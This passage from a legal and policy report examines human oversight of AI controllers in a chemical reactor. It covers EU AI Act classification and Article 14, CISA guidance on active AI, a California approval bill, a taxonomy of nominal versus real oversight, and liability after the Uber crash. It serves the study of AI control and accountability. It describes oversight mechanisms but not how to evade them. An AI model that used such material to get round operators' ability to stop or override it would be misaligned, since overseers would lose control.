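| Adviser that diagnoses a loss of cooling | Advice | Yes, if its stated purpose is to prevent accidents |
| AI that sets the reactor's temperature | Control | Arguable, because the SIS may stop the reaction if the AI fails |
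| AI that decides when the SIS acts | Control | Yes |

The first two systems both give advice, but the law classifies them differently because the classification depends on a system's purpose and the effects of its failure, not on whether a person or the AI acts.

The third is difficult because the amended definition does not specify whether to judge the AI's failure with the other protection layers working. A supplier could argue that the failure endangers nobody because an independent SIS would stop the reaction. But in one of the worked examples, the AI raised the accident frequency sixfold even with the SIS in place.

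McCann FitzGerald reports that the Commission's draft examples for infrastructure exclude a maintenance tool for gas pipelines where the existing safety systems remain independently operational. They also exclude software that provides insights into traffic flow without triggering changes, but include a system that adjusts the traffic lights. The two traffic examples closely match the do-nothing test. However, the draft also includes software that detects anomalies in critical functions of an electricity grid, even though detection alone changes nothing. These examples can be applied to a reactor only by analogy, and the draft predates the July amendment.

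The high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to the law firm Cooley, these dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities.

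This exemption could discourage companies from improving an old controller when model drift is making it less accurate. The amendment doesn't specify whether ordinary retraining is a significant design change. Process-safety law has no such exemption for older models.

Companies that provide or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever the risk category. These measures must take account of employees' training and the setting in which the AI is used. The amendment softened this duty, and companies don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

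### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

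Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so it permits supervised AI control as well as AI advice. An operator who receives advice needs to be able to disregard it, and one who supervises an AI controller also needs to be able to stop the controller safely.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) argues that the requirement for effective oversight rules out a role in which a person can only stop the system or let it continue. It criticises the law for not saying which arrangement should replace that role. An override button on a reactor also doesn't provide effective oversight if the alarm sounds too late for the operator to take over.

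### Official guidance on AI that acts

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies distinguishes passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. For passive systems, it suggests putting the recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. That process suits a proposal to replace a pump next month, but it is too slow for advice an operator needs immediately, such as when a reactor is losing its cooling.

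The agencies urge caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise limiting active control without human involvement and adding points where a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state. On the example reactor, the AI might change setpoints by itself while the cooling valve is less than 80% open but need the operator's approval above that, so the arrangement would switch from control to advice as the spare cooling capacity shrank.

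Plants should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when the AI's performance or safety is inadequate. The agencies want staff to practise checking the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor, and want suppliers to disclose signs that a model can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. The agencies are especially wary of language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

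The official guidance encourages plants to explore explainability tools, but it leaves open whether these tools are adequate for industrial control and does not rely on explanations to make AI safe. This fits the studies of process operators, many of whom misread the explanations they received.

The guidance creates no legal requirements, but a company might still have to explain after an accident why it had ignored such specific advice.

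### California's proposal for human approval

A California bill would have gone further than either the AI Act or the agencies. According to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), it would have required a person to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve each action before the AI carried it out. This would have ruled out supervised AI control as a general practice, but the bill allowed periodic review of the AI's past actions instead if approval would substantially disrupt the system's operation. A fast controller could easily have qualified for this exception, even though its mistakes are the hardest to catch in time.

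The bill listed chemicals among the critical sectors but applied only to state agencies, so it would not have bound a private chemical company. It has not become law. The latest recorded action, on 13 August 2026, was to hold it in committee.

Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again with a narrower bill on electricity and gas utilities (DiFeliciantonio, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, 2026). That bill moved to the inactive file in May at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The California State Senate's *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (2026) lists neither bill among the senator's new laws.

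### Who is responsible when oversight is nominal

A rule that requires a human can be satisfied on paper by someone with little influence over the result. Chiodo and colleagues propose a way to tell the difference, using a concept from computability theory: a program that consults an outside source, called an oracle. Here the person is the oracle. A question to the person is "real" only if the answer can change the result in some way other than stopping the program. This gives three kinds of oversight:

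| Kind | Real questions | On the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The operator can only let the AI run or switch it off |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The operator chooses between 78 °C, 79 °C and a lower feed rate |
| Involved interaction | More than one | The operator reports a separate gauge reading, gets a new diagnosis and then chooses a response |

This classification divides systems differently from the do-nothing test. An adviser that offers one setpoint also counts as trivial monitoring if the operator can only accept or reject it. In a real control room, though, the operator can usually reject 78 °C and enter 79 °C instead. The theory also doesn't cover what happens after someone switches off the AI, when a reactor still needs a safe fallback.

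Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the person the most influence and reveals more of the AI's reasoning. But it takes time, and they argue that it makes responsibility harder to trace. If an operator and an AI exchange information six times before the wrong valve opens, it may be unclear whose contribution caused the mistake. CISA advises logging the AI's actions under the AI's own identity, which would help investigators establish who made each change but would not always explain why.

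The 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car is the clearest warning about oversight that exists in name only. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying them, and it warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Chiodo and colleagues write that the driver also bore civil liability, but Htin reports that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

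Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system. An operator who gets the reactor alarm too late to take over could end up in the same position, even though the company chose the alarm limit, staffing and training, and the supplier built the controller that hid the failing pump. Process-safety law places its main duties on the company, but that doesn't protect the operator from blame in a criminal or civil case.

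In American negligence cases, courts sometimes use the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose an accident at the example reactor would cost $50 million, and supervised AI control has raised its frequency from 0.0001 to 0.0006 a year:

expected extra loss = 0.0005 × $50 million = $25,000 a year

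If an earlier alarm on the cooling valve would remove the increase for $10,000 a year, a company that didn't install the alarm would be negligent under the formula, even if an operator had also reacted slowly. This result depends on how accurately the accident frequency is estimated. If the true increase were a tenth as large, the expected extra loss would be $2,500 and the alarm would no longer be worth its cost.

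Htin proposes making the company responsible for designing a role that a person can perform and for training operators on the AI's failures. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and both they and the company would have to monitor and report failures. This is not current law, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive goes some way towards it for products sold after 9 December 2026. If an AI's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove that a defect caused the harm, a court can presume that it did, leaving the supplier to rebut the presumption.

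When several parties contributed to an accident, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British asbestos cases. Workers had developed cancer after exposure at several employers, and nobody could prove which exposure had caused it, so the court divided liability by each employer's share of the exposure. Shares would be harder to measure in a reactor accident, because a court would have to compare different kinds of contribution, such as a supplier's faulty model, a company's late alarm and an operator's slow response.
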